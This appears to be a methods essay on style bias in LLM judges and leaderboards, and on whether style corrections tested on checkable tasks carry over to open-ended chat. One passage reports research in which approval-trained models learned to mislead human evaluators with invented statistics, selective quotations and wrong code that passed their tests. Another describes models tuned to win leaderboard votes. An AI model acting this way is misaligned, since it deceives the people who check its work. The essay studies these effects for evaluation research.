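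Other tests have found strong biases in capable judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the seven, but it had the strongest preference for Markdown of the five judges that Soumik tested. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and citations to answers without changing their content. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other choices were ties. When Zhao and colleagues added padding instead, all three judges chose the shorter original more than 92% of the time. A correction that assumed the judges liked any extra length would therefore have made their choices worse.

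Even for one judge, the result depends on how the test measures bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of no more than 0.010 for any of 21 judges on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, but in Xu and colleagues' test it chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. An evaluator should therefore repeat the gate for each new judge, each new version of a judge and each style feature.

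### When judges stop seeing real differences

Instead of correcting the scores, an evaluator can tell the judge to ignore style. Zhao and colleagues found that this can cause damage that right-or-wrong pairs don't reveal. They gave three judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citation-style presentation and allowed them to declare ties. Under strict instructions, the judges correctly declared a tie almost every time the answers had the same content.

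The judges could also still tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues report at least 93% accuracy on pairs with one correct answer. The individual figures in their paper (97.7%, 98.0% and 93.0%) come from a two-step procedure described below. The full results for the strict instructions are in supplementary material.

The problem appeared in pairs where both final answers were correct but one had a gap in its support. One question was where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and cite evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only one explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles. The answer with the gap had citation-style formatting, and the complete one was plain. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose it.

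| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, then completeness of support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |
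| Two-step procedure | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Nearly all the lost choices became ties. The large drop under the strictest instruction is unsurprising, because judges were told to ignore missing support. The fourth row is more worrying, because Claude declared a tie 28.5% of the time even though the instruction explicitly allowed judges to prefer the more complete answer. Under the same instruction, on a second set of 50 pairs about financial calculations, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time and DeepSeek only 46%. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing on the first set, so the loss depends on both the judge and the task.

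The mildest warning provided most of the benefit. In a separate set of pairs where people saw little or no difference between the answers, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer, cited answer 50.5% of the time under the ordinary instruction, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. The mildest warning reduced all three figures to zero and worsened the results in the table above by at most three percentage points. It is therefore sensible to start with a mild warning and make it stricter only if the bias remains.

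In the two-step procedure, the judge first reduces each answer to a record of its conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, leaving out the citations. It then compares the two records. The procedure preserved the differences in quality but cost five to six times as much as a single judgement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may already be partly evaluating the answers when it records their gaps.

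### Why right-or-wrong pairs miss this loss

The agreement rate uses only pairs with one correct answer, but the damage occurred in pairs with two. Suppose that in 100 pairs, only model A is correct in 10, only model B is correct in 10, and both are correct in 80. A's explanation is better in 50 of those 80 pairs and equally good in the other 30. A judge that accounts for both correctness and explanation quality gives A 60 wins and 30 ties, or 75 points out of 100 if a tie counts as half. A judge that declares a tie whenever both answers are correct gives A 10 wins and 80 ties, or 50 points. Both judges have an agreement rate of 100%. Comparing the rankings with accuracy doesn't help either, because the models are equally accurate.

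Statistical corrections can hide differences in quality between correct answers, even though they don't create ties. Suppose a judge gives a correct solution with full working a 65% chance of beating an equally correct one with a missing step, which is log-odds of 0.62. If the full solution is longer and the correction subtracts 0.50 for length, the log-odds fall to 0.12 and the chance to 53%. An anchor set of right-or-wrong labels marks both solutions correct and has no preference between them, so this change won't count as a loss when the correction is checked against that set.

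Testing a correction on right-or-wrong pairs reveals any unwanted ties it produces in those pairs. Soumik showed judges each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two choices conflicted. Agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points for all five judges on MT-Bench, where the human labels include ties, although most of these gains were within the margin of error. It fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points for all five on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

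To detect the loss that Zhao and colleagues found, an evaluator needs graded pairs, in which both answers are correct but one is better in a known way. The evaluator can make these pairs by removing a necessary step from a correct solution and checking that people who don't know which version was altered prefer the original. The report should give the share of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer, the worse answer or a tie, before and after the correction. The test set should also include pairs of restyled copies of the same answer, for which a tie is the right choice, because otherwise a judge that never declares a tie could get a perfect score.

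Graded pairs need the same balance of styles as right-or-wrong pairs. The better answer was always the plain one in Zhao and colleagues' pairs, and almost always the longer one in the legal work that Yang and colleagues studied. Removing a step also makes a solution shorter, so some incomplete solutions should include filler text. Style may also influence the people who confirm the labels, but they can check whether a step is missing more easily than they can judge which answer is better overall.

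## Why agreement may not carry over to open-ended chat

Even if style-corrected scores agree with accuracy better than raw scores do on mathematics and code, that result may not carry over to open-ended prompts, which have no single correct answer. Much of what people ask chatbots is of this kind, such as help with an awkward email or a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. Remeli and Hardt limit their findings to tasks with known answers and call the open-ended case an open question.

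An evaluator who trusts the correction on open-ended prompts because it passed on checkable ones makes five assumptions:

- The corrected score follows correctness on checkable prompts.
- Length and formatting influence choices equally strongly on both kinds of prompt.
- Length and formatting are related to quality in the same way on both.
- Correctness stands for what people want from an open-ended answer.
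- The models behave alike in both settings.

If one of these is false, the correction may still work on open-ended prompts, but the test on checkable tasks is no longer a good reason to think so.

In Remeli and Hardt's study, the corrected scores followed correctness only slightly better than the raw scores did. That improvement would have to carry over to open-ended chat, and none of the studies of human votes described earlier measured it.

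### Does style influence choices equally?

Suppose two chatbots are asked for 15% of 240. One replies "36", and the other gives 38 under a heading, with three bullet points of working. Most voters who check will choose 36. If the question is how to make up with a friend after an argument, voters have no number to check and may well choose the answer that looks more thorough. Model judges may do the same, since the repetitions that Remeli and Hardt added had much less effect when exactly one answer was correct.

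The strongest argument for equal influence is that a single style coefficient can produce both patterns. In the invented example below, correctness adds 3 to the log-odds that an answer is preferred, and the correct answer is the longer one in half of the discriminative pairs.

| Effect of length on the log-odds | Longer answer wins when quality is equal | Correct answer wins when longer | Correct answer wins when shorter | Agreement rate |
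|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 99% | 82% | 90% |

In the first row, length has the same effect on the log-odds everywhere. It therefore changes the probability that an answer is preferred a lot when both answers are equally good, but only a little when one is clearly wrong.

The table also shows why a judge's good performance on discriminative pairs is weak evidence of how it will perform on prompts without a right answer. The second judge's preference for longer answers is three times as strong as the first's, but its agreement rate is only five points lower. On advice prompts where the answers are equally good, it would choose the longer one 82% of the time.

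The coefficient may also differ between settings. A longer mathematics answer often contains more steps, while longer advice may contain more options, warnings or sympathy. Token counts don't distinguish these kinds of content, but judges and voters may, as the earlier results on filler and on Arena's search votes suggest.

### When longer answers are better

A correction can fail on open-ended prompts even if style influences choices equally everywhere. Let c be the true effect of one unit of extra length on a judge's preference, and let b be the amount by which quality rises with each extra unit. (Earlier formulas called these γ and ρ.) To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose the judge reports how strongly it prefers one answer on a linear scale, which avoids the complications of logistic regression. When models A and B answer the same prompt:

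preference for A = difference in quality + c × difference in length

The difference in quality has two parts, the difference there would be at equal length and the part that comes with length:

difference in quality = difference at equal length + b × difference in length

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

preference for A = difference at equal length + (c + b) × difference in length

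The regression has no separate measure of quality, so it estimates the effect of length as c + b and removes all of it.

In the next example, c is always 0.5. Model A's answers are on average one unit longer than B's and better by 0.3, so A's raw lead is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on every kind of prompt.

| Prompts | b | Estimated effect of length | Raw lead | Corrected lead | True lead in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
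| Mathematics | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Advice | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Short messages | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The correction is exact on mathematics, but on advice it removes 0.4 of real quality for each unit of length and ranks the worse model first. For example, someone whose landlord won't return a deposit may get a short answer that says to write a firm letter and a longer one that also covers deadlines, evidence and the small-claims court. The longer answer is more useful because of its extra content.

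The slope b can also be negative, because each extra sentence may make a birthday card or a text message worse. In that case, the regression underestimates how much voters favor length and leaves part of that preference in the score, so A's corrected lead is twice its true lead.

Users receive the answers that models actually write, and by that standard A is better on advice. One could still defend the −0.1 there as an estimate of which model would be better if both wrote equally long answers, which is the kind of question Dubois and colleagues designed their correction to answer. On mathematics, where b is zero in the example, the two comparisons give the same result, so a test there can't show which one the correction measures.

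The correction also depends on which prompts are used to estimate the coefficient. If the evaluator applies the 0.5 estimated on mathematics to advice, A's corrected lead is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is right. A coefficient from prompts where length is unrelated to quality can therefore work on prompts where the two are related, as long as voters' preference for length itself is equally strong on both. If a leaderboard's operators instead fit one coefficient to equal numbers of mathematics and advice prompts with similar differences in length, the estimate will be about 0.7 and A's corrected lead will be 0.1 on both. Including the advice prompts thus makes the correction worse for mathematics as well.

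How much b varies has to be measured, but there is little reason to expect it to be constant. In the pairs described earlier, it differed between mathematics and code, even though both are checkable. In LLMBar, whose prompts are general instructions, Xu and colleagues found that the longer answer was better in 56% of pairs in the Natural subset, a far higher share than in the adversarial Neighbor subset.

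The best argument for assuming a similar b in open-ended chat is that models tend to write longer answers when there is more to include, whatever the subject. Passing separately in several domains where length and quality are related in different ways is better evidence that a correction will carry over than passing in mathematics alone.

### What correctness leaves out

In open-ended chat, correctness is only part of what the user wants, and some of the rest may be style. A wedding toast can get every name and date right and still be dull. A table makes a comparison of three phone contracts easier to use, but it is usually decoration in an answer to an arithmetic question. A correction that discounts tables may therefore make preference scores more accurate on arithmetic and less accurate on comparisons.

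Tone can be the whole point of a request. In the votes used for Arena's correction for tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* suggests that some users had typed prompts such as "Roast me" and rewarded chatbots that played along. If so, no single coefficient for a very negative tone can suit both those prompts and most others, to which an insult would be a bad answer. An anchor set of mathematics problems wouldn't reveal this, because none of them would call for an insult.

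Many open-ended answers still depend on facts and reasoning. The costs in a holiday budget have to add up, and advice about a medicine has to give the right dose. A model that makes fewer mistakes on checkable tasks will probably make fewer mistakes in these answers too, which supports using accuracy to separate strong models from weak ones. Accuracy is less useful for comparing two leading models that both add up the budget correctly, because the choice then depends on which hotels they suggest and how clearly they explain the options.

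### Models tuned to win votes

The same chatbot may solve an equation in four plain lines but answer a question about houseplants with six headings and a row of emojis. If the models in an anchor set hardly use headings in their mathematics answers, the test can't show whether the correction for headings works. An evaluator can easily check this by counting tokens, headings and lists in each model's answers to both kinds of prompt. The best reason to expect similar style is that the same trained model produces both sets of answers, and habits such as bold text often appear in both.

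A model trained to win votes may behave differently when people are voting on its answers. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena and fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

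Meta's launch announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", but Meta released a different version to the public (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

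The experimental version may have deserved a higher place than the released version's 32nd, because tuning may have made it better at chat as well as more attractive to voters. The released version's rank is also a poor measure of ability. The Decoder pointed out that scores on the leaderboard were often very close and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranks therefore don't show that style control removed only three of 30 undeserved places.

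The released version did better on tests with known answers. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index based on benchmark results. Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of seven tests. These results don't show that Arena voters were rewarding the abilities that the benchmarks measured, because a different version of the model took second place on Arena. A test of a preference score has to grade the exact version that people voted on.

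In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of Arena. He added that optimising too much for such leaderboards "has led us astray", because it had not produced the version of Meta's own assistant that people used most or liked best. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which the released model did poorly. His claim that the tuning was relatively easy is more credible, because it undermines a score Meta had advertised.

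Training a model for human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, even on tasks that researchers can check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of, usually as predicted by a reward model.

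In one task, the model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for this task, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, which was programming, the reward imitated the checks that programmers tend to make, so a program earned it by passing the two easiest tests.

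People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Mistaken judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
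| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result either. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

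After training on approval, the model argued more consistently for wrong options and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the programmers wrote. Arena's style correction could remove at most the part of a tuned model's advantage that came with extra length or formatting, so the model could keep much of it.

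The figures may not apply directly to current leaderboards. The models date from 2023 and had seven billion parameters, and people judged single answers as right or wrong instead of choosing between two. The programming reward also encouraged code that passes easy tests. Wen and colleagues expect similar effects in other kinds of task but did not test for them.

The problem was detectable because the questions had known answers. If the same training raised approval of a model's career advice, an evaluator would see a higher preference score but have no count of wrong answers to compare it with. Answers with no content have even received the top score on benchmarks that correct for length. A correction that works for ordinary models may therefore fail once developers train models to raise the corrected score.

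### What a failed test shows

Tests on checkable tasks are still useful. If a correction makes scores agree less well with accuracy, it has failed where quality is easiest to define and measure. Anyone who still trusts it for advice or storytelling, where nobody can check the result as directly, needs a reason to think it works better there.

A failed test can therefore be more informative than a passed one. For example, suppose 100 corrections work on open-ended prompts and 100 don't. Of those that work, 90 also pass on mathematics. Of those that don't, 60 pass anyway, because mathematics is different enough that their faults don't show up there. Passing then raises the chance that a correction works on open-ended prompts from 50% to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

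| Result on mathematics | Work on open-ended prompts | Don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Fail | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Before the test, each correction has a 50% chance of working on open-ended prompts. Passing raises this to 60%, and failing lowers it to 20%. A pass still rules out gross errors, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign.

The asymmetry holds only if a correction that works on open-ended prompts usually passes on mathematics too, and this may be false. If models write longer solutions when they work through the steps, and those solutions are more often correct, b may be 0.4 on mathematics and zero on some kinds of advice. A coefficient fitted separately to each kind of prompt would then be too large on mathematics but correct on the advice. If only 60 of the 100 working corrections passed, working and non-working corrections would pass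 equally often, so the result on mathematics would be no evidence of whether a correction works on open-ended prompts.

Finding the cause of a failure can therefore help show whether it will carry over to open-ended chat. If the correction failed because longer solutions contained necessary steps, the fault may be limited to problems that require step-by-step work. If restyled copies of the same answers show that the judge penalizes a kind of formatting that the correction assumes it rewards, the fault is more likely to carry over.

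## Testing whether agreement carries over

The best test of whether agreement carries over would apply the same style correction to mathematics and open-ended chat, then compare the corrected scores with a trusted measure of quality in each. The closest evidence so far comes from studies of whether reward models that recognise correct answers also help to train chatbots that people like.

### From correct answers to Arena votes

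Frick and colleagues tested reward models in two ways and then used them to train chatbots. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 pairs of answers that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena and 2,555 checkable prompts with 32 answers each. The training started from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Arena. Nine reward models each scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was selected. The training then made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the selected one and less likely to write answers like one of the other 15.

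The nine chatbots then competed on Arena, drawing 12,190 votes. They differed only in the reward model behind them, so a higher Arena score suggests a better reward model. The scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. The table shows the correlation between these scores and the reward models' accuracy on each checkable benchmark, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Pearson correlation with Arena score |
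|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.49 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 0.41 |
| IFEval (countable constraints) | 0.16 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.15 |
| Average accuracy on all five | 0.60 |

Frick and colleagues concluded that accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted Arena scores better than the correctness tests did. The best correlation they report for their evaluations as a whole is 0.77, barely higher than the figure for mathematics alone. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives each reward model's accuracy on the difficult prompts among the preference pairs, and the correlation calculated from those accuracies is 0.71.

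With only nine chatbots, none of these differences is reliable. The 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.94 for mathematics and from −0.57 to 0.74 for GPQA. GPQA scores were also unlikely to predict much, because all nine reward models scored between 53% and 59%. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that reward models that judge mathematics well also tend to judge chat well, but it can't show which checkable benchmark best predicts how well they judge chat.

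Frick and colleagues repeated the comparison with style-corrected Arena scores. The correlations with the human preference pairs fell slightly, while those with the correctness tests stayed the same. We would expect this if the preference pairs predict votes partly because style influences both. But the correction changed none of the nine chatbots' scores by more than seven points, so it could hardly have changed the correlations much.

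A baseline that picks the longer answer agreed with voters on 59.8% of the difficult prompts, more often than three of the nine reward models did. On the checkable benchmarks, it was at most 52% accurate. Voters may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may come from better models. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the Arena pairs came from different models, whereas each checkable pair came from a single model.

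A reward model can do well on one measure of agreement and poorly on another, even on the same votes. On the difficult prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with individual votes least often of the nine reward models (56.6%), but its ranking of 20 chatbots was the closest to the voters' ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.95). The chatbot trained with it scored 1173, near the bottom. A test of whether agreement carries over should therefore use the same measure in both settings, which for a leaderboard means comparing rankings.

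### Later comparisons

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 new prompts, most of which came from real chats. For most prompts, the reward model had to pick the one good answer out of four. To test whether the scores predicted performance on other tasks, Malik and colleagues had a chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model chose one. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers they chose.

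This is much stronger evidence than nine chatbots can provide, but it mainly shows that agreement carries over from one group of checkable tasks to another. Six of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers, and the seventh, AlpacaEval, uses a model judge. The result also doesn't repeat Frick and colleagues' comparison with human votes.

The scores were less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train chatbots, with each reward model scoring new answers as training proceeded. Nine reward models with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 produced chatbots of nearly equal quality, averaging 59.5 to 60.7 across nine tasks. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a chatbot that averaged only 54.5, compared with 54.1 before training. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model and chatbot having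 been built from different language models.

Across nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human preference scores of 0.37 for GPQA and 0.56 for the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks with model judges correlate more strongly with the human votes than the two with known answers. That could be because their prompts are more like those on Arena, or because the judges and voters favor the same style.

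*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a large study of conversations and standard benchmarks, but the study covers only four Llama 2 Chat models. Two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly one time in 24, so a study that compares many benchmarks with many kinds of human rating will find some perfect rank correlations by chance.

### How rankings differ between topics

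A test on one topic would be a poor guide to the others if votes on different topics ranked the models in very different orders. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts in their Arena dataset into 53 topics and compared the ranking on each topic with the overall ranking.

| Topic | Spearman correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Above 0.93 |
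| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

These differences don't match the division between checkable and open-ended prompts. Home maintenance consists largely of practical advice, yet its ranking is close to the overall one. Data processing, where many results can be checked, has the lowest correlation with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain these votes, and it attributed Claude's wins to correctness and precision. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the model did not grade the answers.

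Some of the variation must come from chance, because topics with fewer votes have noisier rankings. The high correlations are also weaker evidence for carry-over than they look, because Jung and colleagues used raw votes. A preference for long answers across topics would make the rankings more alike. An evaluator could check this by repeating the comparison with style-corrected scores. If the correlations between topics fell sharply, much of the original agreement would have come from style.

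No measure of accuracy applies to some topics, such as the political and historical disputes in 1,158 prompts that Jung and colleagues found. Answers that took a side beat answers that presented several views in 54% of the 81 votes that named a winner between the two, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%. Knowing which model is better at mathematics would not help anyone judge which of these answers deserved to win.

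### Judging writing when no answer is correct

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict preferences when neither answer contains an obvious error. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, advertisements and other texts. An automatic filter first removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores were at least one point apart.

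The table shows how often models chose the text that the annotators preferred.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models (average of 4) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning (average of 3) | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| The best of those three, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Language-model judges (average of 14) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
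| o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reward models that reason first, but only one model reached that figure, and only in English. The averages for the four ordinary reward models may also be slightly off, because two of them have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

The result for o3 is the clearest sign that agreement on checkable tasks may not carry over to writing. o3 was one of the best judges in Remeli and Hardt's study, where its rankings had an average tau of 0.82 with accuracy. On the Chinese writing pairs, it agreed with the annotators significantly less often than chance. A judge can therefore be very good at finding correct answers yet have writing preferences quite different from those of trained readers. A length correction couldn't be relied on to fix that, because the annotators were rating creativity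 and emotional effect.

The two texts in each pair must be only loosely matched for length, although Ying and colleagues describe them as matched. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones, so the standard deviation of the difference within pairs must be at least 1,209. Many pairs are therefore far from equal in length, and a bias toward long or short texts could have influenced the judges' choices. This also makes the dataset useful for testing whether a correction that removes the effect of length brings a judge closer to the annotators.

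### Whether style matters more in some subjects

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the influence of writing style on grades across subjects. Two language models graded programming, mathematics and essay answers whose style had been changed. The changes had almost no effect on programming grades. In mathematics, they led to a slight penalty, mainly for informal language. In essays, every kind of change led to a large penalty, and the pattern was the same for both graders.

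This result could mean that a style coefficient from mathematics would be too small for writing, but it has two other possible explanations. A grader may give a correct program full marks regardless of the style of its comments, which would hide any preference for formal language. Informal language can also be a real fault in an essay, in which case the grader is right to deduct marks. The study also measured grades for single answers, whereas a preference score depends on choices between two answers. To test whether style has equal influence across subjects, an evaluator has to use the same kind of choice in each subject and change only the style features that the correction is meant to remove.

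### A series of tests

None of these studies tests the same style correction on both checkable tasks and open-ended chat, so an evaluator has to collect that evidence separately. Each test in the table is closer to ordinary chat than the one before, but its measure of quality is less certain.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the correction on one checkable domain and test it on another | The correction isn't limited to one subject | Prompts without a correct answer |
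| Test it on partly checkable prompts | It works on long, free-form answers, as far as they can be checked | Taste, tone and usefulness |
| Compare restyled copies of open-ended answers | Style has the expected influence when neither answer is wrong | Whether longer answers are usually better |
| Compare scores with trusted ratings of open-ended answers | The corrected scores match those ratings | Any taste for style among the raters |

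The evaluator estimates the style coefficients on mathematics prompts and keeps them fixed while fitting model scores to choices on coding prompts. The evaluator can then compare the resulting ranking with accuracy in coding. Including two other rankings helps, one without correction and one with coefficients fitted to the coding choices. The invented values of Kendall's tau below show three possible outcomes.

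| Scores on coding prompts | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Coefficients from mathematics | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Coefficients from coding | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

In outcome 1, the coefficients carry over to coding. In outcome 2, the method works in coding but needs its own coefficients there. In outcome 3, the correction makes the coding ranking worse with either set of coefficients, probably because it removes real differences in quality.

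The test is harder to pass if length and correctness are related differently in the two domains, as in Frick and colleagues' mathematics and coding pairs. The evaluator should also run it from coding to mathematics, and report the worst result as well as the average. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the trained chatbot's Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

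Researchers can also compare the coefficients directly across tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues included separate regressions for different tasks as an exploratory step in their analysis of French votes. Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.30 in mathematics and 0.12 in coding, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08. The difference is 0.18, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.38. It isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the coefficients are equal, because the interval includes differences more than three times as large as the coding coefficient.

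### Prompts that are partly checkable

Many open-ended answers contain verifiable claims. If a prompt asks for a short history of a town's railway, the evaluator can split each answer into claims and check them against reliable sources. But the result depends on whether the evaluator measures the share of true claims or the number. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 30, of which 27 are true. The short answer has a higher share of true claims (100% against 90%), but the long one has more of them (27 against 10). A length correction will look better when judged by the share than by the number. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results, or report both.

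Countable constraints that don't involve length or formatting, such as "Answer without the letter u", let an evaluator check part of a creative answer too. Malik and colleagues used such constraints in RewardBench 2, with two precautions worth copying. They took all the answers to a prompt from the same model, because a poor answer that obeys the constraint isn't clearly better than a good one that breaks it. They also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

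Another part of RewardBench 2 has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. To test a style correction with these questions, an evaluator could write some of the correct answers plainly and others with headings and extra text. A good correction should bring the scores of the correct answers closer together without moving a wrong answer above any of them.

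For advice, experts can write a list of points that a good answer should contain and errors it should avoid. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, uses criteria written by doctors. Such lists cover much more of what users need than a single correct answer does, but longer answers tend to meet more of the criteria.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) corrects for this separately in two kinds of open-ended task, standardised clinical scenarios and real ones. To estimate how scores change with length, it uses answers written under different verbosity conditions for a random third of the tasks of each kind (284 of 852 and 122 of 365). The adjustment then works roughly like this, with zero as the lowest possible score:

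adjusted score = score − slope × (length − reference length)

The reference length is the median length of the models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for the standardised scenarios. With a hypothetical slope of 0.05 per 1,000 characters, a 2,151-character answer that scored 0.60 would drop to 0.55. An answer that scores zero for a safety error can't gain points by being short.

Estimating a separate slope for each kind of task avoids assuming that length matters equally in both. But a model told to write more may add useful findings as well as padding, so the slope can still partly reflect real quality.

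### Restyled copies of open-ended answers

The paired design that Xu and colleagues used for statements about the Moon can also work for advice, explanations and messages. If the same voters or judge also compare restyled mathematics answers, and style influences them equally in both settings, the style coefficients from the two settings should be similar.

For example, suppose the version with headings and bullet points wins 60% of 400 comparisons in mathematics and 75% of 400 in advice. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, and the difference of 0.69 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 1.00. Now suppose one model uses this formatting in all its advice and another uses it in half. The average difference in formatting is 0.5, so if we corrected the advice scores with the mathematics coefficient, formatting would still give the first model an advantage of about 0.35 in log-odds, or 60 Elo points.

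It is hard to decide whether two versions of an open-ended answer are equally good, since a table can be a real improvement, as in the earlier example of phone contracts. A good test is to give people a task, such as finding the cheapest contract over two years. If people who see the table find that contract faster or make fewer mistakes, the table improves the answer, and this pair shouldn't be used to estimate bias. Asking people which version they prefer doesn't help, because the correction is supposed to adjust their preferences.

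### Comparing the scores with trusted ratings

Restyled copies don't show whether the longer answers that models actually write are better. That requires trusted ratings of ordinary open-ended answers, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) provides a formal way to use a small number of them. The method starts with cheap scores from a judge and collects trusted ratings for a random sample of the answers. From this sample it learns a calibration, a rule that turns the judge's score S into a predicted rating f(S). The calibration remains valid for answers from another system only if its errors there average to zero:

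average of (Y − f(S)) = 0

Here Y is the trusted rating. The paper calls this condition transport. It would hold if the judge's score captured everything about an answer that affects its expected rating, but a style bias breaks that assumption. If the judge overrates long answers, a long answer and a short one with the same score will have different expected ratings. But the assumption isn't necessary if an audit shows that the errors in the new setting average to zero.

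An evaluator can use the same check when the prompts change instead of the system. The ratings must mean the same thing for both kinds of prompt, so the evaluator can't use a right-or-wrong mark for mathematics and a 0–100 rating for advice. Experts could instead rate both from 0 to 100, with access to the reference answers for mathematics. The evaluator then learns the calibration from style-corrected scores on mathematics and applies it to a random sample of advice.

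A leaderboard can rank models in the wrong order even if its average error across all models is zero, as in this invented example, where the errors cancel out.

| | Predicted rating on advice | Experts' rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Model B | 66 | 69 | +3 |
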